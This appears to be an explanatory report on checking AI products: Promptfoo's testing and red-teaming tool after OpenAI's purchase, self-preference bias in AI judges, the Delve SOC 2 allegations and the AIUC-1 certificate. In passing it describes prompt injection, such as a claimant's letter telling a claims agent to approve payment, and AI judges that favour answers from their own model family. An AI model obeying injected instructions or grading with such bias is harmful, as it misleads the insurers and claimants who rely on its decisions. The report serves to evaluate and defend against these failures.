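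Researchers were still developing cheaper checks in late 2026. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) presents one for relays, services that pass customers' requests on to models. The check records a fingerprint of each model's answers from a reference service and compares the relay's answers with it. The researchers tested it on 16 models from 10 families and also tried to estimate what share of requests a relay was sending to a different model. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) presents a check for services that apply less reasoning effort than the customer bought, which doesn't need a trusted copy for comparison.

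A buyer that uses such checks has to allow for false alarms. If a check wrongly flags an honest provider 5 percent of the time and the buyer runs it every month, the chance of at least one false alarm within a year is 46 percent. A single failed check is a reason to repeat the test and ask questions before accusing anyone.

A simpler test is for the insurer to run its two hundred old claims through the agent twice in the first week, when it knows which version it has, and count how many decisions differ. It can then run them again every month. If the first two runs differ on four claims and a later run differs from both on 30, the product has probably changed, whatever version number the vendor gives. The insurer can notice this without knowing the right outcome of every claim. At half an hour per file, an adjuster could review those 30 claims in about 15 hours and find out whether the new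 version is better or worse.

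## OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo: the testing tool belongs to a model builder

An insurer that reruns its two hundred old claims every month would soon want software to run and grade them, and Promptfoo is widely used for this. A company can use it to write its own tests, run them on the model version and settings it uses, and keep the results, which avoids much of what went wrong with the sepsis model, the weapons scanners and Llama 4. But in March 2026 OpenAI announced that it was buying Promptfoo, and many Promptfoo users are testing OpenAI's models or choosing between them and a rival's.

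Ian Webster wrote the first version of Promptfoo in his spare time while he led a language-model team at the chat service Discord, according to The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*. He and Michael D'Angelo launched the company in 2024. Its software also automates red-teaming. When an attack works, the software records the result and tries a refined version of the attack.

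### One test from prompt to verdict

Promptfoo's *LLM as a Judge*, a guide for users, gives the example of a company that wants its chatbot to explain how to cancel a subscription. The test has four steps:

1. The tester writes a prompt that asks how to cancel and lists the only facts the chatbot may use: go to Account Settings, click Subscription, click Cancel Subscription and confirm.
2. The tester writes a rubric, which sets out the grading criteria. The answer must mention the account settings, the cancellation button and the confirmation step. It must not invent refund policies or phone numbers.
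3. Promptfoo sends the prompt to the model under test, which is GPT-5 mini in this example, and collects the answer.
4. Promptfoo sends the answer and the rubric to a second model, GPT-5.4, which acts as the judge. The judge returns a pass or fail, a score and a one-sentence reason.

An answer that lists the steps passes, but one that gives a support line and a 30-day money-back guarantee fails because the chatbot made both up. Software that looks for exact wording couldn't grade this test, since there are thousands of correct ways to phrase the answer. People could grade it, but few companies can afford to have staff read thousands of answers after every software change.

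OpenAI (2026) said in its announcement that more than 25 percent of Fortune 500 companies, or at least 125, trusted Promptfoo's tools. Webster and D'Angelo wrote in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that 350,000 developers had used the software and 130,000 used it each month, large numbers for a company of 23 people. They also wrote that "teams" at those Fortune 500 companies relied on it, so the users at some of the companies may be a few engineers with the free version. In mid-2025, Promptfoo had counted just over 30 Fortune 500 companies on its paid platform.

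### The promises and what followed

OpenAI said it would build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for AI agents, which it had launched a month earlier. The insurer State Farm was one of Frontier's first customers. The companies did not disclose the price, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026).

OpenAI promised to keep developing the open-source project and, according to The Next Web, to keep it under its current licence. Webster and D'Angelo promised to continue serving existing customers and to maintain a tool for "any AI model or application", including those of other builders. Neither announcement says how long these promises will last.

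OpenAI appears to have kept them so far. The project's public code repository describes Promptfoo as "now part of OpenAI", which suggests that the sale has closed, although it gives no date. The code still has the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and sell it. Ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks software packages, recorded a new release on May 28, and the documentation has since added newer models from both OpenAI and Anthropic.

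OpenAI has been closing its own testing product, Evals, and recommends Promptfoo as the replacement. It announced the closure on June 3, made existing tests read-only on October 31 and set the shutdown for November 30, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*.

Customers therefore had 180 days to move. A migration guide from OpenAI (2026) describes how to rebuild each test by hand and advises customers to check any rebuilt AI judge before relying on it. Some scores may not match the old ones. An insurer that tracked its agent's score every month could see it jump after changing tools, even if the agent stayed the same. Worse, Gonzales (2026) points out in *OpenAI Evals Shutdown*, the old test could stop running while the company's release process still shows a green light.

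This is a drawback of depending on a builder's tool, but the replacement, Promptfoo, is easier to take elsewhere. It keeps tests in a file that the customer can store with its own software, whereas Evals kept them on OpenAI's platform.

### Other tools and purchases

Model builders have a good commercial reason to offer testing with their platforms, because a customer that can't test an agent may hesitate to deploy it. Their tools don't always favour their own models. OpenAI's Evals could also test models from Google and Anthropic, and *Evaluate external models* shows that OpenAI covered the cost up to a monthly limit of $5 to $200, depending on the customer. Microsoft's *Grader* lists Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the default judge in one of the company's evaluation tools, though users can choose another.

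A buyer can also use a tool that no model builder owns. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, publishes one called Inspect, which lets the user choose one or more models as judges.

Besides Promptfoo, OpenAI bought another testing company, Statsig, as the investor Sequoia Capital noted in *Statsig and OpenAI*. Statsig makes software for product experiments, in which a company compares versions of a feature to see how users respond. This is related to AI evaluation but doesn't involve grading a model's answers against a rubric.

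The market research firm Sacra expects some companies that use models from several builders to switch to more neutral suppliers. Sacra's *Promptfoo Trust Risk Post Acquisition* describes the main risk as "procurement trust, not product compatibility". This is a reasonable guess about buyers' reactions, but their distrust wouldn't show that the tool had become less accurate.

### Where OpenAI's interests could affect a test

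OpenAI has a reason to leave out or delay tests that its own models fail. Some of Promptfoo's ready-made checks already depend on OpenAI's standards for a good answer. One check for factual consistency uses a grading prompt that OpenAI published, and the moderation check sends answers to OpenAI's moderation service. There is no public evidence that OpenAI has removed or weakened a test since the purchase. Outsiders would probably notice a deleted test because the code is open, but they would find it much harder to notice that a test was never written.

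The handling of data about failures in customers' products is a more immediate concern. The customer's own computer always runs the test, but other computers can write the attacks and grade the answers. Under the red-teaming defaults described in Promptfoo's *Data Handling and Privacy*, the software sends the prompt, the product's answer and the grading criteria to Promptfoo's servers if the customer has no OpenAI key or login. If the customer has an OpenAI key, the same work goes through the customer's OpenAI account.

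With either default, a company that red-teams an agent built on Claude may be sending OpenAI a list of Claude's weaknesses. Customers can choose another builder's model for this work, but many ready-made attack sets, including those for insurance and medicine, run only on Promptfoo's servers unless the customer buys a version that runs entirely inside its own network. The repository's claim that "your prompts never leave your machine" refers to ordinary evaluations and may not cover red-teaming.

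Promptfoo's *Privacy Notice*, updated four days after the announcement, allows the company to share personal information with "others in our corporate group". The notice excludes data that Promptfoo processes for business customers, so a business has to check its own contract for limits on sharing. Promptfoo documents these data flows openly, and nobody has shown that OpenAI used a customer's test failures to improve its models or to compete with a rival. A buyer should still agree in writing on how its data may be shared and used before it sends anything sensitive.

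OpenAI could also benefit if its own models did the grading. For ordinary evaluations, Promptfoo picks a default judge based on which builder's credentials it finds on the customer's computer, according to Promptfoo's *Model-graded metrics*. A customer with credentials only for OpenAI gets GPT-6 Sol, even when it is testing an OpenAI model. If the customer specifies the model under test in one particular setting and doesn't name a judge, that model grades its own answers. In red-teaming, according to Promptfoo, a single setting selects both the model that writes the attacks and the model that grades the results.

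These defaults don't show that OpenAI has tilted the tool. An older copy of Promptfoo's documentation lists GPT-4 as the default judge for everyone, so the current defaults depend less on OpenAI than the old ones did. Promptfoo also warns users that "GPT prefers GPT outputs" and recommends a judge different from the model under test. But Promptfoo is less careful in its own examples. In the subscription test, one OpenAI model grades another, and a sample panel of three judges uses only OpenAI models, which Promptfoo says is so that users can run it with one key. Nobody has measured how much these choices affect customers' results, but experiments on AI judges give good reason for concern.

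The last possible conflict is that OpenAI could gain by adding rivals' new models to Promptfoo late or by keeping the best features for Frontier. Before the purchase, Promptfoo added the major builders' models at about the same pace. Its *Release Notes* for November 2025 list Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 together. The current documentation still covers models from all three companies, and there is no sign that rivals get worse support. A buyer can watch for delays by comparing the date a rival releases a model with the date Promptfoo supports it.

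### Do AI judges favour their own family?

Self-preference is an AI judge's tendency to rate its own answers higher than they deserve. Family preference is the same tendency towards answers from other models in its series. Both are hard to measure, because a judge that often picks its own or its family's answers may be picking the better ones.

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by having every judge grade the same answers. They used larger and smaller models from four open-weight families, and no judge graded its own answers. Each of the four judges compared all six pairs of families on 194 prompts, once in each order, for a total of 9,312 judgements.

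The Qwen judge supported Qwen's answers 16 percentage points more than it supported other families' answers. But Qwen's answers were the strongest in the experiment, and the other judges rated them highly too, so the researchers kept the answers the same and changed the judge.

| Family that wrote the answers | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other judges | Family preference, in points |
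|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |

All four model families benefited when a related model was the judge, by an average of 6.7 points. Yi's judge seemed unbiased by the obvious calculation because Yi's weaker answers hid the benefit.

To check whether hidden differences in quality explained the result, the researchers also used verdicts from people who didn't know which model had written each answer. Adjusting for those verdicts did not reduce the family preference, but the check is limited because the two people whose labels the researchers kept agreed on only 266 of 400 pairs. Familiarity is a likelier explanation. Text from their own family was about twice as predictable, word by word, to the models acting as judges, and adjusting for this reduced the effect by 61 percent. The researchers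 do not claim that familiarity causes the preference.

The order of the answers was an even bigger problem. When the researchers swapped the two answers, the judges changed their verdict on 55 percent of pairs. A buyer that runs each comparison in only one order can't trust the result much, whichever family the judge comes from.

These were older open-weight models, so the numbers may not apply to GPT-6 Sol. Other studies suggest that the size and even the direction of the effect depend on the model and the task. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges gave higher scores to their own families after controlling for quality, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested judges that handle images as well as text and found that all of them favoured their own answers, GPT-4o relatively weakly and Gemini 2.5 Pro relatively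 strongly.

Some judges support their own model family less than other judges do. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the Gemma judge supported its own family 3.8 percent more than the other judges did and the Llama judge 2.6 percent more, but the Qwen judge supported its own family 2.8 percent less. Awuni and colleagues found the opposite for Qwen. *UDA* (2025) reported a much wider range, with models rating their own answers anywhere from 38 percent lower to 90 percent higher than other judges did.

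Judges have less room for favouritism when a question has a definite answer. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025) found little self-preference when models graded answers taken directly from a passage. An insurer therefore has less reason to worry about a judge that checks a payment amount than about one that picks the better of two letters to a claimant.

### A biased judge and 500 comparisons

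Suppose the insurer is choosing between two claims agents that are equally good at writing those letters. Agent A uses a model from the judge's family, and agent B uses a rival's. The insurer runs 500 comparisons, and the judge picks A 55 percent of the time. That rate is realistic because the judges in the experiment by Awuni and colleagues gave their own families 55.1 percent support on average.

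Agent A wins 275 comparisons and B wins 225. If the judge had no preference, each agent would be expected to win 250, with a standard deviation of

√(500 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 11.2

A's total is 25 wins above 250, or 2.2 standard deviations. An unbiased judge would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, just under 3 percent of the time. The result is statistically significant by the usual 5 percent standard, so a report could accurately say that A "significantly outperformed" B.

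The significance test makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it can't distinguish a better product from a biased judge. Running more comparisons doesn't average out the bias, and it makes the biased result look more significant. With 2,000 comparisons, A would win about 1,100, which is 4.5 standard deviations above an even split.

The insurer can expose the problem by giving the same 500 pairs to a second judge from B's family. Suppose that judge picks B 55 percent of the time, and the two judges' verdicts compare as follows.

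| | B's judge picks A | B's judge picks B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's judge picks A | 175 | 100 | 275 |
| A's judge picks B | 50 | 175 | 225 |
| Total | 225 | 275 | 500 |

Each agent now has a statistically significant win when the judge is from its own family. The judges disagree on 150 pairs. Each judge picks its own family's agent in 100 of those and the rival's in the other 50. Judges without a family preference would split these disagreements about evenly, and 100 to 50 is about four standard deviations from an even split.

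The second judge shows that the choice of judge affects the result, but not which judge is wrong. Agent A might be better, with only B's judge biased. To find out, the insurer can ask its adjusters to choose the better letter in each of the 150 disputed pairs, without telling them which agent wrote each letter. If the agents are equally good, the adjusters should pick A's letter about 75 times, and a count below 63 or above 87 would be unlikely. If A's judge was right about every disputed pair, they would pick A's letter 100 times.

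Labelling the disputed pairs would take one adjuster 75 hours, at half an hour per pair. This works better than labelling a random 100 of the 500 pairs, because pairs on which the judges agree give no information about which judge to believe. The random sample would also have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way, which is too wide to distinguish 50 percent from 55.

Promptfoo recommends checking a judge against 30 to 50 examples labelled by people, and rewriting the rubric until the judge matches their labels more than 90 percent of the time. This is a good way to catch a badly written rubric, but it would probably miss a bias like the one here, which changes only about two verdicts in 40.

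### The case for a tool that a builder owns

OpenAI can give Promptfoo access that an independent company would struggle to get. Webster and D'Angelo said the sale would let them use research on the models and the systems that run them, which could help them find weaknesses earlier. When a customer finds a failure in an agent on Frontier, OpenAI can also change the model, whereas an outside tester can only report the problem and wait for a fix. These benefits are plausible, but OpenAI has not published results that show faster fixes.

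Cost is a stronger argument. According to Sacra, Promptfoo's free version includes every evaluation feature, works with models from every builder it supports, and limits only the amount of red-teaming. A large owner can afford to keep it that way. For a small insurer, the realistic alternative to a free tool from OpenAI may be no testing.

Customers can also read the code. They can see which instructions an ordinary evaluation gives the judge, compare each release with the last, and keep using an old version if they dislike a change. But they can't check which model or instructions produced the attacks that Promptfoo generates on its own servers.

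A buyer can avoid most of the conflicts without giving up the tool. The insurer could run Promptfoo on its own old claims, as some buyers already do with tests they build themselves, and write its own misleading claimant letters instead of using the hosted attack sets. It could use two judge models from different builders and have adjusters settle the disputed cases. OpenAI would then have little influence over the result, even though it owned the software.

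## Certificates buyers ask for: the Delve allegations and the AIUC-1 standard

An insurer that tests a claims agent on its own old files still has dozens of other software suppliers to check, and its purchasing department will just ask most of them for a certificate. In the US this is usually a SOC 2 report, an accountant's signed opinion on a company's security controls. In March 2026 an anonymous group accused Delve, a startup that helps companies get these reports, of writing the auditors' conclusions in advance for hundreds of customers, which Delve denies.

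Even an honest SOC 2 report gives a buyer no evidence that an AI product works. In October 2026 the accountants' institute that sets the rules for SOC 2 announced that it would pair the report with AIUC-1, a newer certificate that requires tests of the AI agent itself.

### What a SOC 2 report covers

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the rules for SOC (System and Organization Controls) audits. Only a licensed accounting firm may do the audit, as Oliver explains in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*. The audit produces an attestation report, in which the company makes claims about its controls and the auditor signs an opinion on whether those claims hold.

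The company writes a large part of the document. In *Delve* (2026), DeepDelver, the group that made the accusations, explains who should write each part.

| Part | Who writes it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor's report | Auditor | The scope of the audit and the auditor's opinion |
| Management's assertion | Company | A signed statement that the company's claims are accurate |
| System description | Company | The products, suppliers and security measures |
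| Controls and tests | Company lists the controls; auditor writes the tests and results | What the auditor checked and found |
| Other information | Company | Optional remarks, such as why a control failed |

One control might require the company to close an employee's accounts within a day of their departure. The auditor could pick 25 people who left, compare each leaving date with the access logs, and record any late closures as exceptions. In a Type I report, the auditor judges only whether the controls were well designed on a certain date. In a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period, such as three months.

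Every SOC 2 report covers security, and a company can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and "processing integrity". A report could show that the claims agent's builder limits who can open claimants' medical records, but an agent on a secure system could still underpay every claimant. Processing integrity comes closest to accuracy, because it concerns whether a system handles data completely and correctly, but the auditor tests the builder's controls and doesn't measure how many claims the agent gets right.

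### How purchasing departments use the reports

Chio (2026) argues in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* that purchasing teams demand a SOC 2 report, vendors' sales teams hurry to get one, and nobody looks much further. Chio runs a company that helps buyers assess their vendors, so he stands to gain from this criticism, but accounts from the vendors' side are similar. An AI startup can lose a sale because it doesn't have a report. Constantin (2026) reports in *While tech week talks AI, Scytale is talking about what’s actually killing* that Scytale, a compliance company, made this the message of its billboards during New York's tech week.

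DeepDelver's members, whose company was a vendor, say that quite a few large companies never opened its SOC 2 report and just checked off an internal requirement. Others sent long questionnaires and asked for supporting documents, such as the results of a penetration test, in which security specialists try to break into a system. The vendor had no such results and lost several sales while it was stuck in these reviews.

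In *The Delve Scandal*, an article from the law firm Jackson Lewis, Lazzarotti warns against treating SOC 2 as a box to tick. With an AI product, this habit can also leave accuracy unchecked. If the insurer's purchasing form has a line for security but none for accuracy, the file on the claims agent will look complete once the SOC 2 report arrives, even though nobody has asked whether the agent pays the right amounts.

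### The allegations against Delve

Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar founded Delve in 2023. Delve sells software that gathers evidence for audits, and it promised to use AI to make customers compliant in days instead of months. In July 2025 it raised $32 million at a valuation of $300 million, according to Chio. Delve first quoted DeepDelver's company $15,000 for SOC 2, then dropped the price to $6,000, with a penetration test and a second certification included, when that company seemed ready to choose a competitor.

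DeepDelver alleges that Delve gave customers ready-made evidence to accept, including minutes of board meetings that never took place. According to DeepDelver, Delve's software then wrote the auditor's tests and conclusions, and a few audit firms signed the results without testing anything. DeepDelver also alleges that Delve let customers publish web pages listing security measures they had not adopted.

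The group says its members come from several of Delve's customers, which gives them first-hand knowledge but also a reason to blame Delve. They admit their company adopted policies it knew were inaccurate and kept quiet when Delve's software gave a buyer false answers to a security questionnaire.

### The evidence in the leaked files

In December 2025, someone emailed hundreds of Delve's customers that a spreadsheet linking to their audit reports was open to the public. DeepDelver obtained the files, which included 494 SOC 2 reports, 259 of them Type II. It searched them for distinctive sentences from the system description. One sentence, about scanning devices automatically, appeared in 493 reports, and another, with a grammatical error, appeared in 492.

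Of the 494 reports, 493 shared particular sentences in a part that the audited company should write, though companies could have got those sentences from a template. News coverage often describes the 493 less precisely, as nearly identical. The exception was a report from a subsidiary of a listed company, which had written its own description. According to DeepDelver, even that report had the same controls and auditor's conclusions as the rest.

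The auditors' test results are stronger evidence. All 259 Type II reports stated that the auditor couldn't test the response to security incidents "because there no security incidents reported", with the same word missing. All 259 also stated that no customer had left during the audit period and that no significant staff changes had occurred. If each company had a 95 percent chance, independently of the others, of keeping all its customers for three months, which is generous, the chance that all 259 would do so is 0.95^259, or about 1 in 590,000.

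Some drafts contained the auditor's opinion and test results before the customer had supplied a company description or a signature. In one file, apparently from a trial run of the software, somebody had typed "g" as the company's name, and the file still included an independent auditor's report on the company.

If the files are genuine, somebody wrote the conclusions before an auditor could have examined the evidence. What the auditors did afterwards is harder to establish. DeepDelver compared the draft and final reports of two companies, found that only the auditor's digital signature had changed, and says the same is true of the other companies in the spreadsheet. If so, the auditors either tested nothing or left no trace of their tests in the reports. Their working papers would show which, but auditors don't normally publish those.

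### Delve's reply

After the leak, Kaushik emailed customers to say that the accusations were "falsified claims", that their audit reports were valid and that the spreadsheet linked to drafts. Delve also published an article claiming that no two of its audit reports were the same.

Delve gave a fuller reply after DeepDelver's exposé appeared in March. *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), from the cybersecurity research firm IANS, summarises the reply. Delve said that it doesn't issue compliance reports and that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions. It described the ready-made evidence as standard templates, and said that customers can choose their own auditors and that the firms in its network are widely used.

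Templates could easily explain why the companies' descriptions looked alike, although this is hard to reconcile with Delve's earlier claim that every report was different. They don't explain identical test results well, because an auditor has to record what happened at each company. Delve is right that the auditor who signs an opinion is responsible for it, which matters in deciding whom to punish but doesn't help a buyer who relied on an untested report.

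Three of Delve's best-known customers, Lovable, Wispr Flow and 11x, announced that they were moving to competitors, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*.

### Investigations and lawsuits

The allegations remained unproven when Chio wrote about them in late May 2026. In an undated notice on its page *System and Organization Controls*, AICPA says it is looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor it doesn't name. It promises to act against members who broke professional standards, skipped the profession's quality reviews or lacked a licence. It can also refer cases to the state boards of accountancy. The notice includes no findings.

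AICPA has taken more definite steps on peer review, in which accounting firms review each other's work. A firm must undergo a review every three years, according to AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025). A public body inspects the auditors of listed companies, but it does not inspect SOC 2 work. A new firm's first peer review is ordinarily due 18 months after the firm enrols. Pearlman, in *The Gap in AICPA Peer Review for New CPA Firms*, points out that the firm can advertise its enrolment during that time even though nobody has checked its work.

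In May 2026, the AICPA told peer reviewers that looking at a single SOC 2 audit is often not enough. If a firm's deadlines look unreasonably short, or other warning signs appear, reviewers may compare about five audits and last year's reports. Audits with identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests count as "nonconforming", according to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. Comparing audits addresses the pattern that DeepDelver described, because a copied report can look sound on its own.

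A reviewer's usual remedy is corrective work, such as changes to the firm's quality system. In *An open letter to AICPA and ISO accreditation bodies* (2026), the compliance company Probo complains that bad audit firms kept their licences even after people repeatedly reported them to AICPA. Probo published the letter in March, before the new guidance.

The reporting on lawsuits is too weak for a buyer to treat any suit as established, let alone its claims as true. Captain Compliance's *Sued, Breached, and Betrayed*, a blog post from a company in the same industry, says that several law firms are investigating a data breach at the AI company Mercor, which it links to Delve. Law firms often announce such investigations to find clients, and a breach at a company with a SOC 2 report doesn't show that the audit was false. Wemoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*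 says that a class action followed the exposé and that Y Combinator, the startup investor that had backed Delve, cut ties with it.

### Why a copied report can reach a buyer

A vendor that needs a SOC 2 report to close a sale has little reason to want a thorough audit. It will tend to choose whichever compliance platform promises the fastest result, so platforms compete on speed. DeepDelver says Delve reassured DeepDelver's company that none of Delve's customers had ever failed an audit. That claim would appeal to a vendor but should worry a buyer, because if everyone passes, buyers can't use the report to tell a careful company from a careless one.

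The auditor, in turn, can come to depend on the platform, because a platform that recommends auditors can take away hundreds of fees, while the builder in an ordinary issuer-pays arrangement can take away only one. DeepDelver estimates that more than 99 percent of Delve's customers used one of two audit firms over a six-month period, though Delve disputes that it limited their choice.

Low fees make thorough work unlikely too. DeepDelver says a director of one of those firms offered it a SOC 2 audit and another certification for less than $2,000 in total, but DeepDelver did not publish the messages. If half of that pays for the SOC 2 audit and an auditor's time costs $100 an hour, the fee covers less than ten hours to examine dozens of controls and write the report. Carl Mayes, the AICPA vice president responsible for firm quality, said that some firms rely too heavily on outside platforms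 without applying their own judgement. He was describing the market as a whole, so a buyer can't avoid the problem just by rejecting reports connected with Delve.

A buyer who reads the report can catch some of these problems. In the subsidiary's report, the company claimed that the audit covered all five categories, but DeepDelver found that the auditor had tested only security. A buyer could have noticed this by comparing the company's description with the auditor's tests. A large purchasing department holds reports from many vendors, so it can also search them for identical test results, as AICPA now asks its reviewers to do.

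IANS recommends checking an auditor's credentials, its business ties to the compliance platform and how many clients it audits each year. It also advises companies to pick five to ten of their own security claims at random and confirm that they have current evidence for each. The insurer could ask the builder of the claims agent to do this check on a video call, for instance by showing the access logs for the last few employees who left.

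### AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a small private company, publishes AIUC-1. The standard's six principles are data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society, according to arc42's *AIUC-1*. Adversis' *Navigate 51 Requirements Across 6 Principles*, an unofficial guide, counts 51 requirements. For example, a company must log what its AI system does and tell people when they are dealing with an AI, according to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*.

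The audit firm Schellman says certification starts with AIUC's staff helping the company fix any gaps. AIUC then attacks the agent with realistic threats, looking for invented facts, leaked data, harmful answers and unsafe use of software tools. It also tries prompt injection, hiding instructions in material the agent reads. Finally, an accredited auditor examines the evidence and decides whether the company meets the standard. CompliancePoint says a company with good AI governance may need only five to ten weeks to get certified.

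Sensiba, an accounting firm that sells these audits, says the auditor must review the working product's code, configuration and logs, and that the agent is tested with thousands of hostile prompts. BSI, a British standards and certification company, describes its own part more narrowly, as an audit of policies, processes and operational controls. Under either description, evaluators have much more than black-box access.

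A SOC 2 report would not show whether the claims agent obeys an instruction in a claimant's letter to approve payment. AIUC-1 testing could show this, but it would not measure how often the agent's payment decisions match those experienced adjusters would make on the insurer's own files.

Vendors may describe the result more broadly. When Fieldguide (2026), which makes AI agents for accountants, announced its certificate, it said the process "validates that Fieldguide's AI agents operate safely" in demanding work. In a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, AIUC itself recommended more than a general certificate, calling for a separate conclusion on each high-risk deployment. That conclusion should identify the system, its limits, the remaining risks and the changes that would require a new assessment.

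### The offering with AICPA

AICPA and AIUC announced their joint offering on October 19, 2026. They called it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). It combines a SOC 2 audit with AIUC-1 certification and includes new tests every quarter (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*, an opinion article in Fortune).

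Quarterly tests shorten the time customers spend using an untested version. If the builder of the claims agent replaces the underlying model at a random point between tests, customers will use the new version for about six weeks on average before anyone tests it, and for three months at most. With yearly audits, the average would be six months.

Independence is the weaker point. Desai writes that if a firm helped to design the controls it evaluates, its objectivity deserves scrutiny. That concern applies to AIUC, which helps companies fix their gaps and then runs the technical tests. The separate auditor is a safeguard, and Schellman says it acts only as an assessor, never as an adviser. But the auditor arrives after AIUC has run the tests and has to rely on AIUC's results unless it repeats some of them. Desai's article discloses that her company also earns money from this work.

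In June 2025, the accounting firms Deloitte, EY and PwC said they were preparing to sell AI assurance, according to the Financial Times' *Big Four Firms Race to Develop Audits for AI Products* (2025). The AICPA has an interest in the certificate's success because many of its members could earn fees from the audits.

### Would an insurer test more honestly?

AIUC links its standard to insurance. A company whose agent passes can seek cover for losses that the agent causes. The Financial Times reported that some insurers had begun to cover losses from malfunctioning AI tools such as customer service chatbots. In principle, insurance solves the main problem with SOC 2, which is that an auditor usually keeps its fee even if it passes a bad product. An insurer that covers the product has to pay when it fails.

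Suppose 100 builders apply for insurance and 20 of them have faulty agents. Each year, a faulty agent has a 10 percent chance of causing a $2 million loss, and a sound one has a 1 percent chance. A good test costs the underwriter $5,000 per applicant and catches every faulty agent. The underwriter could sell a policy that covers the full loss for $40,000 a year, or one that pays at most $250,000 for $10,000 a year.

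| | Full cover | Cover capped at $250,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly payout for a faulty agent | $200,000 | $25,000 |
| Expected yearly payout for a sound agent | $20,000 | $2,500 |
| Underwriter's result if it insures all 100 without testing | Loses $1.6 million | Earns $0.3 million |
| Underwriter's result if it tests and rejects the 20 faulty agents | Earns $1.1 million | Earns $0.1 million |

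With full cover, honest testing is worth $2.7 million a year to the underwriter. With capped cover, it costs the underwriter $200,000. More generally, testing pays if

q(pC − m) > t

where q is the share of applicants with faulty agents, p is the yearly chance that a faulty agent causes a loss, C is the payout, m is the premium and t is the cost of testing one applicant. Here the left side is $32,000 with full cover and $3,000 with the cap, against a test that costs $5,000.

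The $250,000 cap doesn't make the agents any safer. If one causes a $2 million loss, the other $1.75 million falls on the builder, the buyer or the people the agent harmed. The insurer buying the claims agent should therefore ask for the policy's limit before treating the cover as a sign of quality. A $50 million policy would be much better evidence than a $250,000 one, provided the underwriter priced it after seeing the test results.

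Exclusions have a similar effect, because the underwriter has no financial reason to test for losses it won't pay. An agent might underpay thousands of injured workers by $200 each without causing any single loss large enough to claim for. A policy might also exclude discrimination or regulatory fines. In October 2026, the chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh said insurers' AI exclusions could create uncertainty, according to a headline carried with Insurance Journal's *EC-Council Acquires Cyber Insurance Academy, Expands AI Risk Education* (2026).

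AIUC also profits when companies adopt the standard it writes. Suppose an underwriter like the one in the example charges $20,000 for each certificate and nothing to applicants who fail. With capped cover, it would earn $600,000 a year more from lenient testing than from honest testing, compared with $200,000 more without the fee. With full cover, it would still earn much more from honest testing. A simple remedy is to charge the same fee whether or not the agent passes, though applicants might still go elsewhere if too many failed.

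The incentive also depends on who pays the claims. If AIUC arranges a policy that another insurer backs, a lenient test costs that insurer money while AIUC keeps its fees. That insurer would then have good reason to check AIUC's work, and a buyer could ask whether it has.

Sensiba says that the research organisation MITRE, the Cloud Security Alliance and a Stanford University laboratory helped AIUC develop the standard, and that more than 250 security leaders support it. Many of these leaders work for companies that buy AI products, so they have reason to object if the requirements become too easy. The best evidence of the certificate's value would be insurance claims records showing whether certified agents cause fewer or smaller losses than similar uncertified agents. Until underwriters publish such records, the argument from insurance is a reasonable theory whose strength depends on the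 terms of each policy.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and its certifiers

The builder's certificate in the opening example would probably be for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard published in late 2023. It applies to an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures a company uses to control its work on AI. A builder could find that its agent gets one claim in ten wrong, assess the risk, assign someone to monitor it and still meet the standard.

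A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, has set rules for the certifiers since July 2025. EVS's *Auditing AI management systems* (2025) says it adds to the general rules for bodies that certify management systems and is meant to ensure that auditors have specialised knowledge of AI. BSI, which sells certification to ISO/IEC 42001, says the new rules let companies rely on auditors with consistent skills and sufficient rigour.

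These rules should make it harder for an unqualified firm to issue certificates, but the builder still chooses and pays its certifier. DeepDelver's allegations also covered certificates for ISO/IEC 27001, the corresponding standard for information security, so this kind of certification can face the same commercial pressure as SOC 2.

| | SOC 2 Type II | AIUC-1 | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|
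| What it covers | Security and related controls | An agent's safeguards and the controls around them | How a company manages its work on AI |
| Who examines it | A licensed accounting firm | AIUC and an accredited auditor | A certification body |
| A question it could answer about the claims agent | Can former employees still open medical records? | Does the agent obey instructions hidden in a letter? | Is someone responsible for reviewing the agent's errors? |

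Schellman, which audits against both standards, presents AIUC-1 as a complement to ISO/IEC 42001 because AIUC-1 adds technical tests of a product's safeguards. AIUC-1 certification covers particular agents, while ISO/IEC 42001 certification covers a company's management system and can be limited to some of its offices or activities. The insurer should check that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate includes the team that builds the claims agent.

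## Anthropic and Accenture: evaluators paid by the company they evaluate

A certificate for a claims agent gives an insurer little information about the agent's underlying language model, which the builder has often licensed from a larger company. In September 2026 one such company, Anthropic, announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside Anthropic and examine its Claude models. Anthropic pays for this work, and Accenture also makes money by helping businesses adopt Claude.

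### The agreement

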